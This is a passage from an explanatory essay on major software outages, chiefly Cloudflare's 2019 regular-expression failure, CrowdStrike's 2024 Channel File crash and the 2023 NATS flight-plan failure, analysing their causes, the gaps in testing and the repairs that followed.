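Cloudflare sent rules out by a different route, through Quicksilver, a system that copies settings to every machine on its network and also carries changes made by customers. Quicksilver handled about 350 changes a second, and 99% of them reached every machine within 2.29 seconds. Cloudflare released rules quickly because attackers may start using a weakness soon after it becomes public. In May 2019, for example, it had quickly pushed out a rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software.

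The 2 July change was a minor improvement, but Cloudflare's written procedure allowed any rule change to go worldwide at once. The firewall team had handled 476 change requests in the previous 60 days, about one every three hours, and presumably few were emergencies. Bluehs, who joined the team after the outage, says Cloudflare had been favouring speed a little over safety.

The fault raised alarms around the world within minutes, so a rollout stage with even a modest amount of customer traffic would very probably have exposed it. The release to employees alone might have missed it if their requests were few or unlike those of customers.

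### The missing guard and the silent tests

A guard that would have helped stop a regular expression from using too much processor time existed until a few weeks before the outage. Engineers removed it by mistake while refactoring the firewall's code (reorganising it without meaning to change what it does) to reduce the firewall's processor use.

Removing the processor limit had no visible effect, because the limit changes the firewall's behavior only when an expression runs long enough to exceed it. If Cloudflare had kept a test that ran a deliberately slow expression and checked that the firewall stopped it, the test would have failed on the day of the refactoring.

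Surfing Complexity asks why such an outage had not happened before, and whether engineers had never written a pattern like this or the guard had been catching them. Graham-Cumming doesn't say. If the guard had been catching bad patterns, removing it made an existing habit of writing them dangerous. If it had never acted, the first pattern that needed it came after it was removed.

The test suite ran a large number of requests against the rules and checked that the firewall blocked the ones it should and let the others through. It did not measure processor use, and the old build logs showed no increase in running time. Graham-Cumming does not explain why the slow rule did not lengthen the tests. A possible reason is that the pattern is slow only on long texts. On twenty characters it takes a few thousand steps, which a modern processor completes in well under a millisecond. If the test requests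 were mostly short, the rule would not have slowed the tests noticeably.

Reviewers were also unlikely to spot the problem. A regular expression specifies what to match but not how the engine should match it, so reading one doesn't show how much processing it needs. According to Surfing Complexity, most programmers probably don't know how the engines work. Graham-Cumming fairly calls the expression "poorly written", but to catch the fault, the colleague who approved it would have needed to know that PCRE backtracks and to think of long requests without an equals sign.

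### Eleven causes, and the ways in that nobody had practised

Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes and warns that naming a single root cause "may obscure the reality". Five explain why the outage happened. An engineer wrote a regular expression that could backtrack heavily, and the processor limit that might have contained it was missing. The engine did not guarantee a limit on running time, the tests could not detect excessive processor use, and the procedure let engineers release a non-emergency change worldwide all at once. Changing any one of these might have prevented the outage or made it much smaller.

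The other six concern what happened next. The alert for the drop in global traffic took too long to fire, the plan for undoing a change was too slow, and Cloudflare was late in updating its public status page. Customers could not reach their control panel or use Cloudflare's API, because both ran through the failing servers, so they had no way to turn off the firewall for a site.

The last two were about staff access. Cloudflare's staff logged in to the internal control panel through Access, one of the company's own products, which was down with everything else. They also could not reach the build system or the system that tracked changes. There was a workaround, but they seldom used it and had not practised it well. Some engineers had no working credentials, because a security feature disables the account of anyone who doesn't use the control panel often.

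That feature makes sense because a forgotten account is useful to an intruder. But many engineers need the control panel only when something has gone badly wrong, and the feature locks those engineers out. Surfing Complexity notes the irony that a company with few severe outages gets little practice at handling them. Google's advice to run rarely used code on purpose applies to people too, and Graham-Cumming says Cloudflare needed to hold drills on the bypass.

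The access problems delayed use of the kill switch by at most five minutes, the time between the proposal to use it and its use, which was less than a fifth of the outage. Somebody with working credentials did get in, but if nobody had, the kill switch would have been useless.

### The repairs

Cloudflare stopped all releases to the WAF and put the processor guard back. Staff then inspected all 3,868 managed rules by hand for other expressions that might backtrack too much. Graham-Cumming reports that they completed the inspection but not how many such expressions they found. That number would have helped answer Surfing Complexity's question of why the outage had not happened sooner.

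The company also planned to measure each rule's running time in its tests by 19 July. This would catch a pattern like `.*.*=.*` only if the test requests included long texts that the pattern doesn't match. Rule changes would go out in stages like other software, except in an emergency. Cloudflare also promised to automate status page updates and to create a way to take the customer control panel off its own network in a crisis.

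Cloudflare's most thorough repair was moving the WAF in July 2019 to an engine modelled on RE2, a library whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In his postmortem, Graham-Cumming had considered the simpler remedy of replacing `.*` with `.*?`, which makes a backtracking engine try the shortest match first. This cuts the count for "x=x" from 23 steps to 11 and keeps it at 11 with twenty x's, but it helps only when there is an early match to find. When the pattern also required a semicolon at the end, a text with twenty x's took 5,353 steps either way.

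Cloudflare's 2020 article reports that the new engine brought no measurable change in processor use and fewer very slow requests, but that the first version of its store of prepared expressions took a "staggering" amount of memory. Bluehs says the engine is a little slower than PCRE and uses slightly more resources, and that the team had to rewrite some rules for it. He still thought the switch was worthwhile because it rules out a repeat of the same failure.

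Graham-Cumming wrote in 2019 that, with all the changes, "such an outage will never recur". That is a reasonable claim for runaway regular expressions, because preventing them now depends on a property of the engine and no longer on the care of whoever writes the next rule. As Surfing Complexity points out, Cloudflare had to keep its route for sending a rule to every machine in seconds, because it still needs that speed during attacks. Other kinds of fault could still spread that way, and in 2025 Cloudflare had further worldwide outages after changes that reached its whole network within seconds or minutes.

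## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a twenty-first field that no earlier update had used

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of detection patterns, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The file exposed a counting error that CrowdStrike had shipped five months earlier. One part of its software was written for 21 pieces of data, but another supplied only 20. Every test and earlier update had left the twenty-first unused, so the error had caused no problems.

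CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) documents the mechanism unusually well and includes part of the memory of a crashed machine. It doesn't explain how the two counts came to differ.

### The sensor, the kernel and the two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to detect and block attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If one of them makes a bad memory error, Windows closes that program and the others carry on. The same error inside the kernel stops the whole machine.

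CrowdStrike accepted that risk because code in the kernel can see every process that starts and every file that a program changes, and can block a harmful action as it happens. Windows also loads CrowdStrike's kernel driver, a component that runs inside the kernel, early in start-up, so the sensor is already running when malware tries to launch ahead of ordinary programs. Other security companies commonly use kernel drivers too.

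CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions, which contained code, after a long series of internal tests and Microsoft's certification programme for drivers. Between versions, it sent out Rapid Response Content, which consists of patterns of suspicious behaviour, in numbered Channel Files. These files are configuration, like the shop's table of fees. Their names end in .sys, as those of Windows drivers do, but they hold no executable code, as CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) points out.

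CrowdStrike sent the patterns by the faster route, as Cloudflare did with its firewall rules, because attackers change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike ran Microsoft's certification tests with the Channel Files that were current at the time, so a file written a month later would run inside the certified driver without being covered by the certification.

Four terms from CrowdStrike's report are needed to follow the fault.

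- A Template Type is like a blank form, built into the sensor's code, with a fixed set of fields for one kind of activity.
- A Template Instance is a completed form, in which a CrowdStrike engineer has entered what each field should match.
- The Content Validator is a program that checks completed forms before CrowdStrike releases them.
- The Content Interpreter is the part of the sensor that compares the completed forms with events on the computer.

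CrowdStrike also kept a Template Type Definitions file, which recorded how many fields each form had.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a Template Type for attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that programs on a Windows computer use to pass data to each other. The definitions file gave this type 21 fields, but the code that collected the data passed only 20 values to the interpreter. CrowdStrike later repaired the sensor by adding the missing value, so 21 was the intended number.

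An engineer could put a specific pattern or a wildcard in each field. A wildcard matches any value, like the `.*` in Cloudflare's rule, so the interpreter could accept field 21 without reading its value.

| Field | Value supplied by the sensor | Entry in the form | What the interpreter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | yes | pattern or wildcard | compared the value with the pattern, or accepted anything |
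| 21, in all tests and updates before 19 July | no | wildcard | accepted anything without reading a value |
| 21, in one form sent on 19 July | no | pattern | tried to read a value that was not there, and Windows crashed |

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new forms for this type in a new version of Channel File 291. One of them had a real pattern in field 21. Programs routinely create named pipes, and the next time one did so on a computer with the new file, the interpreter tried to read the twenty-first value.

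The values were in an array, a list stored in consecutive places in memory. Each of its 20 places held the eight-byte address of a record of one piece of text. A twenty-first place would have begun 160 bytes after the start, just past the end of the array. Reading from there is an out-of-bounds read.

The memory addresses that CrowdStrike published show what the interpreter read past the end of the array. On that machine, the record for field 1 began exactly where the array ended. Its first bytes held the length of a text, 106, followed by what look like leftover bytes, and the interpreter read the two together as an address. The code checked that the address was not zero, to guard against an empty value, but this meaningless number passed the check. Windows had no valid memory at that address. According to the crash record, a program's own error handling cannot catch this kind of fault in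 the kernel, so the whole computer stopped.

The mistake was in code that had been on customers' computers since February. The engineer who wrote the July update had filled in a field that CrowdStrike's own definitions file listed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) is misleading on this point, because it says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests that the update was too long.

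### The twelve test cases and the stress test

CrowdStrike had tested the new Template Type by hand and automatically. The automatic tests used 12 fixed cases that the developers had chosen to represent normal use. These tests checked that the right data passed through the sensor and that the sensor raised the right alerts. Somebody selected the data for the test file by hand and put a wildcard in field 21 of every form. CrowdStrike ran the same cases during development and again when it built releases, so the repeat runs could not reveal anything new about that field.

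CrowdStrike does not say why the testers always chose a wildcard. A wildcard is the natural entry for a field that nobody uses yet, and "representative" test cases tend not to exercise such fields. Tossing a coin in each of the 12 cases to choose between a wildcard and a pattern for field 21 would almost certainly have produced at least one pattern, since the chance of 12 wildcards is 1 in 4,096.

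As with the shop's old-carrier flag, the fault depended on a single setting, so 21 tests, each with a real pattern in a different field, would have covered it.

The stress test missed the fault for a different reason. It was meant to find out whether the new type slowed computers down or produced too many detections, so CrowdStrike used a form that would match any possible value. Such a form reacts to every event and loads the sensor heavily, which made it suitable for measuring performance, but it did not need to read field 21.

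CrowdStrike also lists fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, among the tests it runs before certification. By 6 August 2024 the company had fuzzed the named-pipe type and was extending the method to the code for other kinds of Rapid Response Content. It had apparently not fuzzed this part of the sensor before the outage.

### A validator that used the same wrong count

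On 19 July, the Content Validator checked the new forms against the definitions file and passed them because they used 21 fields, the number the file allowed.

The validator correctly checked Channel Files against the definitions file, which is its job according to CrowdStrike's own glossary, although CrowdStrike calls the fault a logic error in the validator. The weakness was that the tool engineers used to write the forms took its fields from the same file. Both the tool and the validator therefore allowed 21 fields, and neither used the sensor's code, which supplied 20.

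The validator checked the update against the same definition used to write it, so it could not detect an error in the definition itself. To catch the missing value, it needed a count taken from the sensor. Running the new form in a real sensor would also have caught the fault, even if nobody had suspected the count.

CrowdStrike tested the Template Type with one Template Instance when it created the type. It checked later instances with the validator but did not run them in the interpreter before release. Running the July instance on one Windows computer would very probably have crashed that computer within minutes.

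The sensor on each customer's computer also checks that a Channel File comes from CrowdStrike's servers and has arrived unaltered. These checks are meant to stop an attacker from planting a false file. The file of 19 July passed them because it was exactly what CrowdStrike had sent.

### Why four successful updates proved nothing about field 21

After the stress test, CrowdStrike released its first form for the named-pipe type on 5 March 2024. It sent out three more updates between 8 and 24 April, and all worked as intended. By 19 July the type had been in use on customers' computers for 136 days.

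The good record of earlier updates was no evidence that field 21 worked. As long as every form had a wildcard there, no event on any computer could expose the fault.

A sensor with the fault and one without it would have behaved identically on each of the 136 days, so an engineer who thought in March that there was a one-in-ten chance that field 21 was broken should still have thought so on 18 July. Successful updates can raise confidence only in what they use, such as file delivery and the fields that contained real patterns.

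CrowdStrike's procedure relied on the assumption that once a Template Type had passed its tests, new instances of that type were safe. Each update that worked seemed to confirm this, but none had used the twenty-first field, and the first update that did proved the assumption wrong.

For the same reason, releasing the March and April updates in stages would not have revealed the fault. The 19 July file, however, was likely to crash any computer with the affected sensor at the next named pipe event, so releasing it to a few hundred machines first would have been enough to expose the problem. CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for Rapid Response Content, so the file went to customers without a smaller release first. Google Cloud had a similar crash in 2025 while processing policy data.

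### The damage, and why a new file could not repair it

The day after the outage, Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. The disruption was large relative to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run essential services. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines among those disrupted. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% over the next 11 days, reducing its market value by $25 billion.

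Cloudflare ended its 2019 outage with a kill switch that reached every server in about two minutes, but such a switch works only on machines that can still receive an instruction. CrowdStrike's sensor keeps its Channel Files on the computer's own disk, and Windows loads the sensor's driver early in start-up, so a computer that restarted could read the same file and crash again. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* describes continual restarts. CrowdStrike could send out a corrected file, but a computer had to stay up long enough to download it. If it could not, somebody had to access it outside its normal start-up.

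Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers. CrowdStrike says many systems were back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

Repair times varied greatly between customers. Delta Air Lines cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million passengers, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft have claimed that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

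According to CRN's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft now lets administrators run repair scripts remotely in Windows' recovery environment, a small separate system for repairing a computer that will not start properly. A tool like that would have spared some customers a visit to each machine.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike published its analysis on 6 August 2024, 18 days after the outage. By then, some of the repairs were in place and others were scheduled.

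| Weakness | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields with the number of values | The tool that builds the sensor compares them for every Template Type | written 19 July, in use from 27 July |
| The interpreter could read past the end of the array | A bounds check, and a check that the array has as many values as the content needs | added 25 July, general release planned by 9 August |
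| The sensor supplied 20 values | The sensor supplies 21 | general release planned by 9 August |
| The validator relied on the definitions file | Field 21 may contain only a wildcard | in place by 6 August |
| | The validator rejects forms that use more fields than the sensor fills | planned by 19 August |
| Tests used a wildcard in field 21 | Automatic tests use a real pattern in every field of every type | in place by 6 August |
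| New forms went out without a trial and without stages | CrowdStrike tests each form and releases it in stages, and customers can choose when and where to receive it | in place by 6 August |

The first repair was a check that would have caught the fault before release. CrowdStrike wrote it on the day of the outage, which suggests that it was simple. It helped that the engineers by then knew which two numbers to compare. While building the check, they confirmed that no other Template Type had the same mismatch.

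The second repair, a bounds check, did not require such knowledge. It is a general precaution that programmers often have to add themselves in C++, the language of the interpreter. With the check in place, the interpreter would not have read field 21, whatever the reason for the missing value. The sensor would have failed open, and the computer would probably have kept running without that one detection. Failing open is debatable for security software in general, but here the alternative was a computer that did not work at all.

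CrowdStrike says this failure can no longer recur, and the claim is convincing for Channel File 291 because several of the repairs would each prevent it. The most useful changes against other kinds of fault are testing every form and releasing updates in stages, because neither requires anyone to predict what might be wrong.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. Some outsiders had claimed that attackers could use the out-of-bounds read to take control of a computer. CrowdStrike denies this, saying that the interpreter only compares the value it reads with a pattern and never writes to memory or runs anything as a result. It says the outside reviewers examined these claims.

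### The lawsuits, and what they might bring to light

The public record still lacks an account of how the work was organised, apart from allegations in a lawsuit by CrowdStrike's shareholders. Citing former employees, they alleged that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team" and that its executives put speed above everything else. The first allegation, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's report, which describes manual and automatic tests in some detail.

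Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026. He found that the shareholders had not plausibly shown that the company's statements were false or that it had meant to defraud anyone. He did not have to decide whether CrowdStrike's testing had been adequate. The shareholders did not amend their complaint or appeal, and the judgment is final, according to the legal notes (*Commitments and Contingencies*) in CrowdStrike's annual report of March 2026.

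Delta's lawsuit has gone further. The airline sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, alleging gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass, among other things. On 16 May 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let most of it proceed. By March 2026 the two sides were in discovery, when each must give the other relevant documents and testimony. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that both suits were still pending in June 2026. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

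Discovery could reveal details missing from the company's own analysis, such as who maintained the two counts and whether anyone had proposed a staged rollout for content. Those details may never become public if the companies settle.

Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike. Judge Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims, and they appealed. The US transport department investigated how Delta treated its passengers and closed the investigation after finding that they received prompt refunds and adequate help.

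CrowdStrike's expenses for the incident, after insurance, came to $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the year after. The total of about $178 million is roughly a third of the loss Delta alone claims.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss how their products could rely less on the kernel. On 17 November 2026 it announced the general release of the resulting Windows endpoint security platform for Windows 11. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes how Windows itself monitors files, processes and some other parts of the system and passes the events to a security product running in user mode, which can then ask Windows to block an action. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the computer if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

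If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode in 2024, the same read past the end of the array would probably have crashed only the sensor. The counting error would have remained, and the computers would have lost the sensor's protection until someone fixed the error. ilSoftware.it similarly notes that, on the new platform, a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow a computer down or apply a wrong rule.

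Microsoft has not banned security companies from the kernel. Eight of them, including Microsoft, have given dates between late 2026 and the first half of 2027 for supporting the platform. CrowdStrike has given the first quarter of 2027 for Falcon. Its chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have, so CrowdStrike evidently intends to keep a driver in the kernel. It has not said whether the Content Interpreter will stay there too.

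## Fastly 2021, UK air traffic control 2023 and Google Cloud 2025: data no one had sent before

CrowdStrike's sensor worked until an update used a field that no earlier update had used. Other organisations have also run faulty code without trouble for weeks or years, until someone sent it a new kind of data. In June 2021 a customer of Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for other firms, changed a setting, and most of Fastly's network began to return errors. In August 2023 one airline's flight plan stopped the program that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control. In June 2025 Google crashed part of its own cloud service with a record containing blank fields.

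### Fastly: one customer's setting

Fastly runs a content delivery network, a large group of servers that store copies of websites' pages and send them to visitors. Each customer has a configuration that sets how the servers handle its pages. Customers change these configurations routinely, according to *Inside the Fastly Outage* (2021), an analysis by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes.

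On 12 May 2021 Fastly began to release software with a bug that only a particular configuration could trigger, under particular circumstances. No customer met both conditions until early on 8 June, 27 days later. In *Summary of June 8 outage*, which Fastly published that day, Rockwell writes that the customer's configuration change was valid and caused 85% of the network to return errors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that visitors could not reach the New York Times, the Guardian, Reddit, Twitch or the British government's homepage.

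Fastly's monitoring detected the problem within a minute of the first errors at 09:47 UTC. Engineers found the configuration responsible at 10:27 and disabled it, and services began to recover at 10:36. Rockwell says that 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes, which is also 10:36, but his timeline shows most services recovered only by 11:00. ThousandEyes says the outage ended at about 10:50. Fastly may have counted its own servers while ThousandEyes looked at what visitors saw, but neither company explains the difference.

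Disabling the configuration was enough to end the outage, but the faulty code stayed on the network for almost seven more hours, until Fastly began to release a fix at 17:25.

Rockwell doesn't explain how one customer's setting could stop the pages of so many others. Each server probably used the same program for many customers, so a failure while handling one of them took down the rest. This fits the remedy he proposes, which is for Fastly to make fuller use of WebAssembly, a format that lets a server run pieces of code in separate compartments so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the others.

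It is harder to say why the bug went undetected. Two days after the outage, Fastly had still not disclosed the configuration, according to ThousandEyes, and Rockwell does not describe the other circumstances required to trigger the bug or how the company had staged its release. A rollout of ordinary size would not have met a very rare combination of configuration and circumstances, but better test configurations might have caught one that was merely unusual. Rockwell wrote that Fastly would find out why its testing had missed the bug, and that the company "should have anticipated it" even though the conditions were specific. Outsiders cannot judge whether that criticism is fair without knowing the conditions.

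### A flight plan with two points called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, lost its automatic handling of flight plans for almost six hours. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost £75 million to £100 million in total. About 300,000 passengers had flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. NATS also investigated, and its account includes the route data from the flight plan that caused the failure.

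NATS had used FPRSA-R, the program that failed, since 19 September 2018. Its supplier was the company now called Frequentis Comsoft. In almost five years, the program had processed over 15 million flight plans without causing a delay.

The program had to find the part of each flight that crossed UK airspace. An airline files its route as a short text of named points, often joined by airways, which are fixed routes with points of their own. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds the points in between and sends the UK both the filed route and the much longer list. For a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that day, the longer list had 53 points, including the airports.

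NATS has not published the code, but the two investigations describe the search closely enough to write a simplified version.

```
entry = first UK point in the long list
for each point in the long list, from the UK's far edge onward:
    if the filed route has a point with that name:
        exit = the place of that name in the filed route
        stop searching
```

The program searched for an exit point that the airline had named. It compared only names, without checking where in the filed route a matching name appeared. These are the relevant points and the times at which the aircraft was due to pass them.

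| Place in the long list | Point | Expected time (UTC) | Had the airline named it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota | 05:38 | yes |
| 25th | APSOV, the entry to UK airspace | 11:32 | yes |
| 48th | SITET, the exit from UK airspace | 12:30 | no |
| 49th | ETRAT | 12:33 | no |
| 50th | DVL, Deauville in France | 12:36 | no |
| 51st | LGL | 12:41 | yes |

The program found the entry at APSOV. It correctly skipped SITET and ETRAT because Eurocontrol had added them. Then it reached Deauville, which the airline had not named, but the airline had named Devil's Lake, which has the same three-letter code, DVL. The program found that code in the filed route and took Devil's Lake as the place where the aircraft would leave the UK, although it would pass there almost six hours before reaching the UK.

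One more condition in the search, limiting it to the part of the filed route after the entry point, would have prevented this. The program would have found no "DVL" there and would presumably have moved on to LGL.

The flight plan complied with international rules. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share their abbreviation with another, and the industry tries to keep these duplicates far apart. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold for the failure to occur. Among them, the two waypoints with the same name had to lie on either side of the UK, and the airline's plan had to include the first but not the second. The plan also had to omit the point where the flight would actually leave UK airspace. The same flight had run before without trouble because its exact route changes from day to day.

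### Identical backups that fail together

When the program found an exit that came before the entry, it raised a critical exception, an error that prevented it from continuing. It disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. A backup took over at once, received the same flight plan, made the same search and stopped in the same way. Both were out of action within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival at 08:32 local time.

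The backup had its own hardware, power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software. This setup protects against a broken machine or a cut cable, which NATS and the supplier say was its purpose. It doesn't protect against a software fault, because both copies will do the same thing with the same input. When both systems fail from the same cause, engineers call it a common mode failure.

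The obvious fix is a backup program written by a different developer. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical equipment, such as radar and the radio links to aircraft, but told the CAA's panel that developing and approving a second flight-plan program would cost too much. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that had one. The panel asked for a review of the policy but did not insist on a second program.

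It would have been cheaper to stop the backup from reading a flight plan that had just disabled the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented this. A backup with the same code would then have kept processing every other plan. During Fastly's outage, some customers had a more expensive kind of backup and could send their visitors through a rival company's network.

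Google has since had a similar failure in an electrical control system. A data centre in the UK lost power on 20 October 2026, according to an incident report (Google Cloud, 2026). The site had two main feeds from the grid, A and B, and engineers had opened the circuit breaker on B for repairs. When a fault in an underground cable cut off A, a controller should have started the diesel generators, but neither it nor a standby controller did.

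Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which sat on the grid's side of the breakers. The sensors correctly showed that feed B was live, but the logic did not check whether the breaker was open, so both controllers treated the site as still having power. Its batteries ran out within minutes, and customers had problems for a little over six hours. The staff had tried to move the load to another source remotely, but the same voltage reading blocked that too.

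The fault in the controllers had been harmless as long as every live feed was also connected. Google found the problem on feed B in a quarterly generator test six days before the outage, and the repair left a feed live but disconnected, the one arrangement that the controllers misread. The quarterly tests had apparently never included that arrangement. Since the outage, Google has tested automatic starting under the site's full load and has begun to check controllers of similar design elsewhere.

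### Why the flight-plan program stopped on purpose

Air traffic controllers use the route data to keep aircraft apart, and NATS regards a wrong route as more dangerous than a missing one. The program's designers wanted it to stop and sound an alarm when it could not interpret the data. It therefore failed closed, and NATS recorded no safety incident that day.

NATS and the supplier gave the panel several reasons why the program could not set aside one bad plan and go on to the next. Messages about a flight build on one another, so if the system loses an original plan, a later amendment to it may be corrupted. The program also could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The exception also interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and passed it to a member of staff.

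These arguments are unconvincing because stopping the program sharply reduced the number of flight plans NATS could process. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, against the 700 to 800 that the program handled in a typical busy hour. NATS had four hours of processed plans stored, but these went out of date as aircraft changed their routes and times, and staff had to spend much of their effort correcting them. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Those limits applied only to aircraft that had not yet taken off from European airports. Aircraft already crossing the Atlantic still had to have a safe service.

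After long discussions, the panel still held that the system should have quarantined the faulty plan. A later test supports this view by showing that it had been possible to set this particular plan aside. In June 2024, an engineer at NATS rebuilt the 2018 version of the program in a simulator and gave it the same flight plan. That version detected that the route made no sense, passed the plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others.

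That does not settle what a program should do with an error nobody foresaw. The 2018 version had a check for nonsensical routes, and an engineer who writes such a check knows what it means when it fails. An unexplained exception may be a sign of a wider fault, which makes stopping easier to defend. The CAA has said it will work with NATS to make sure the program can keep running after errors nobody specified in advance, which is harder than repairing the search.

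### Four hours to find one message

Engineers on site first restarted the software at 08:59, the usual remedy, but it stopped again. They called a specialist, who was on call at home because of the holiday. When his remote attempts also failed, he set out for the control centre at Swanwick. He arrived at 11:47, delayed by heavy traffic. He and his colleagues then turned the machines off and on again several times until 12:28, without success.

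Restarting the program did not help because of a different system, the switch that passes Eurocontrol's messages to the flight-plan program. The switch keeps each message in a queue until the program confirms that it has finished processing it. The program stopped before confirming the faulty plan, so the plan stayed at the head of the queue. After each restart, the program reconnected to the switch, received the same plan and stopped again. Staff had created another queue to hold back new messages, but the faulty plan had already passed that point, and they did not know it was still in the switch's queue.

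NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the company had told staff to move the waiting messages to a separate queue, which isolated the faulty one before anyone knew what was wrong with it. The program processed test plans at 13:26 and was back in automatic service at 14:27. NATS lifted its last restrictions at 18:03.

The panel and NATS agree that an earlier call would probably have shortened the outage. Engineers had followed the procedure, which escalated the problem one level of support at a time. The log entry gave the time of the error but did not identify the plan, and NATS's expert on the program had not seen that error message before. The panel also found no clear documentation of how the two systems were connected, and that nobody was in overall charge of the incident.

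Keeping more engineers on site would have been poor value by comparison. NATS estimated that having a second-level specialist on the premises at all hours would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, or £57.5 million to £84.5 million over the program's five years in service. That is close to the cost of the outage. The specialist would not have had to drive in, but his restart did not work, so the main gain would have been reaching the supplier sooner. The panel favoured extra cover only in the busy summer months.

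### The check that disappeared in 2021

The condition had been missing from the search since 2018. NATS had described the right behaviour in a guide for the supplier, who overlooked it while writing the code. Most accounts describe the fault as dormant for five years, but a separate check for nonsensical routes would have caught its consequences between 2018 and 2021.

In 2021 Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the program to handle free route airspace, where airlines choose their own paths between fixed entry and exit points. The new version left out the check. NATS had never known that the check existed, and when the supplier investigated the outage, it traced the error to the 2018 code alone. The panel learned the full story only in July 2024, after finishing its report, and added an appendix.

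The program could therefore stop this way only from 2021 onward. Like Cloudflare's engineers in 2019, the supplier had removed a guard that had never visibly done anything. Fewer than 15 million plans had passed through the vulnerable version, but NATS maintains that the 15 million figure still measures how rare the combination is, because no such plan had reached the earlier versions either.

NATS tested the 2021 version with more than 400,000 flight plans, some of which had duplicate names in other arrangements. If plans like the one from Los Angeles turn up once in 15 million, a random sample of that size has under a 3% chance of containing one. NATS concludes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination, and the supplier agrees.

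Testers did not need to rely on random traffic, however, because NATS's own guide covered duplicate waypoints and described what the program should do with them. A tester working through the guide could have found the fault with a single made-up flight plan. NATS admits that not all the steps in the guide had become formal requirements, which probably explains why nobody did this. It also says that checking the supplier's code was not its responsibility. The panel accepted that but told NATS to review how it makes sure that its suppliers test enough.

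The regulator, the CAA, audited neither the 2018 system nor the 2021 rewrite. It audits only a selection of the changes that NATS reports to it, chosen mainly by their effect on safety. It judged correctly that a failure would not endanger aircraft, but the panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much air traffic a failure would delay.

### Google Cloud: blank fields in every region

Google published a detailed report on its outage of 12 June 2025, and Ventrata, an affected customer, reposted it in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services before they go through, to see whether the sender has permission and whether the request is within the customer's usage quota. Copies of the program run in each of Google's regions and read the rules from a database in their own region.

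On 29 May Google added code for further quota checks and released it region by region without problems. But the new code would run only when Google put a certain kind of policy into the databases, and there was no such policy during the release. Google admits that "the code path that failed was never exercised during this rollout" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). The staged release therefore showed only that the new code did no harm while it was idle.

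Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy went into the databases with some fields unintentionally blank. Where the program needed a pointer, which is the address of a piece of data in memory, it found a null pointer, which does not point to any data. Programmers usually test for this before they use an address, as CrowdStrike's had done, but Google's new code had no such test and no other way of handling the error, so Service Control crashed.

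Quotas apply to a customer's use of Google Cloud worldwide, so Google had built the databases to copy every change to all regions almost instantly. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that the underlying system, Spanner, is designed to keep data in many places up to date in real time. Google had rolled out its code over days, but the blank fields that triggered the fault reached every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control read them and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. As at Swanwick, restarting didn't help because the same data was still there.

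Requests to many Google products then failed. The outage also disrupted Spotify and some of Cloudflare's services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). Ventrata told its customers that it was having trouble with online orders and payments.

### The red button and the herd

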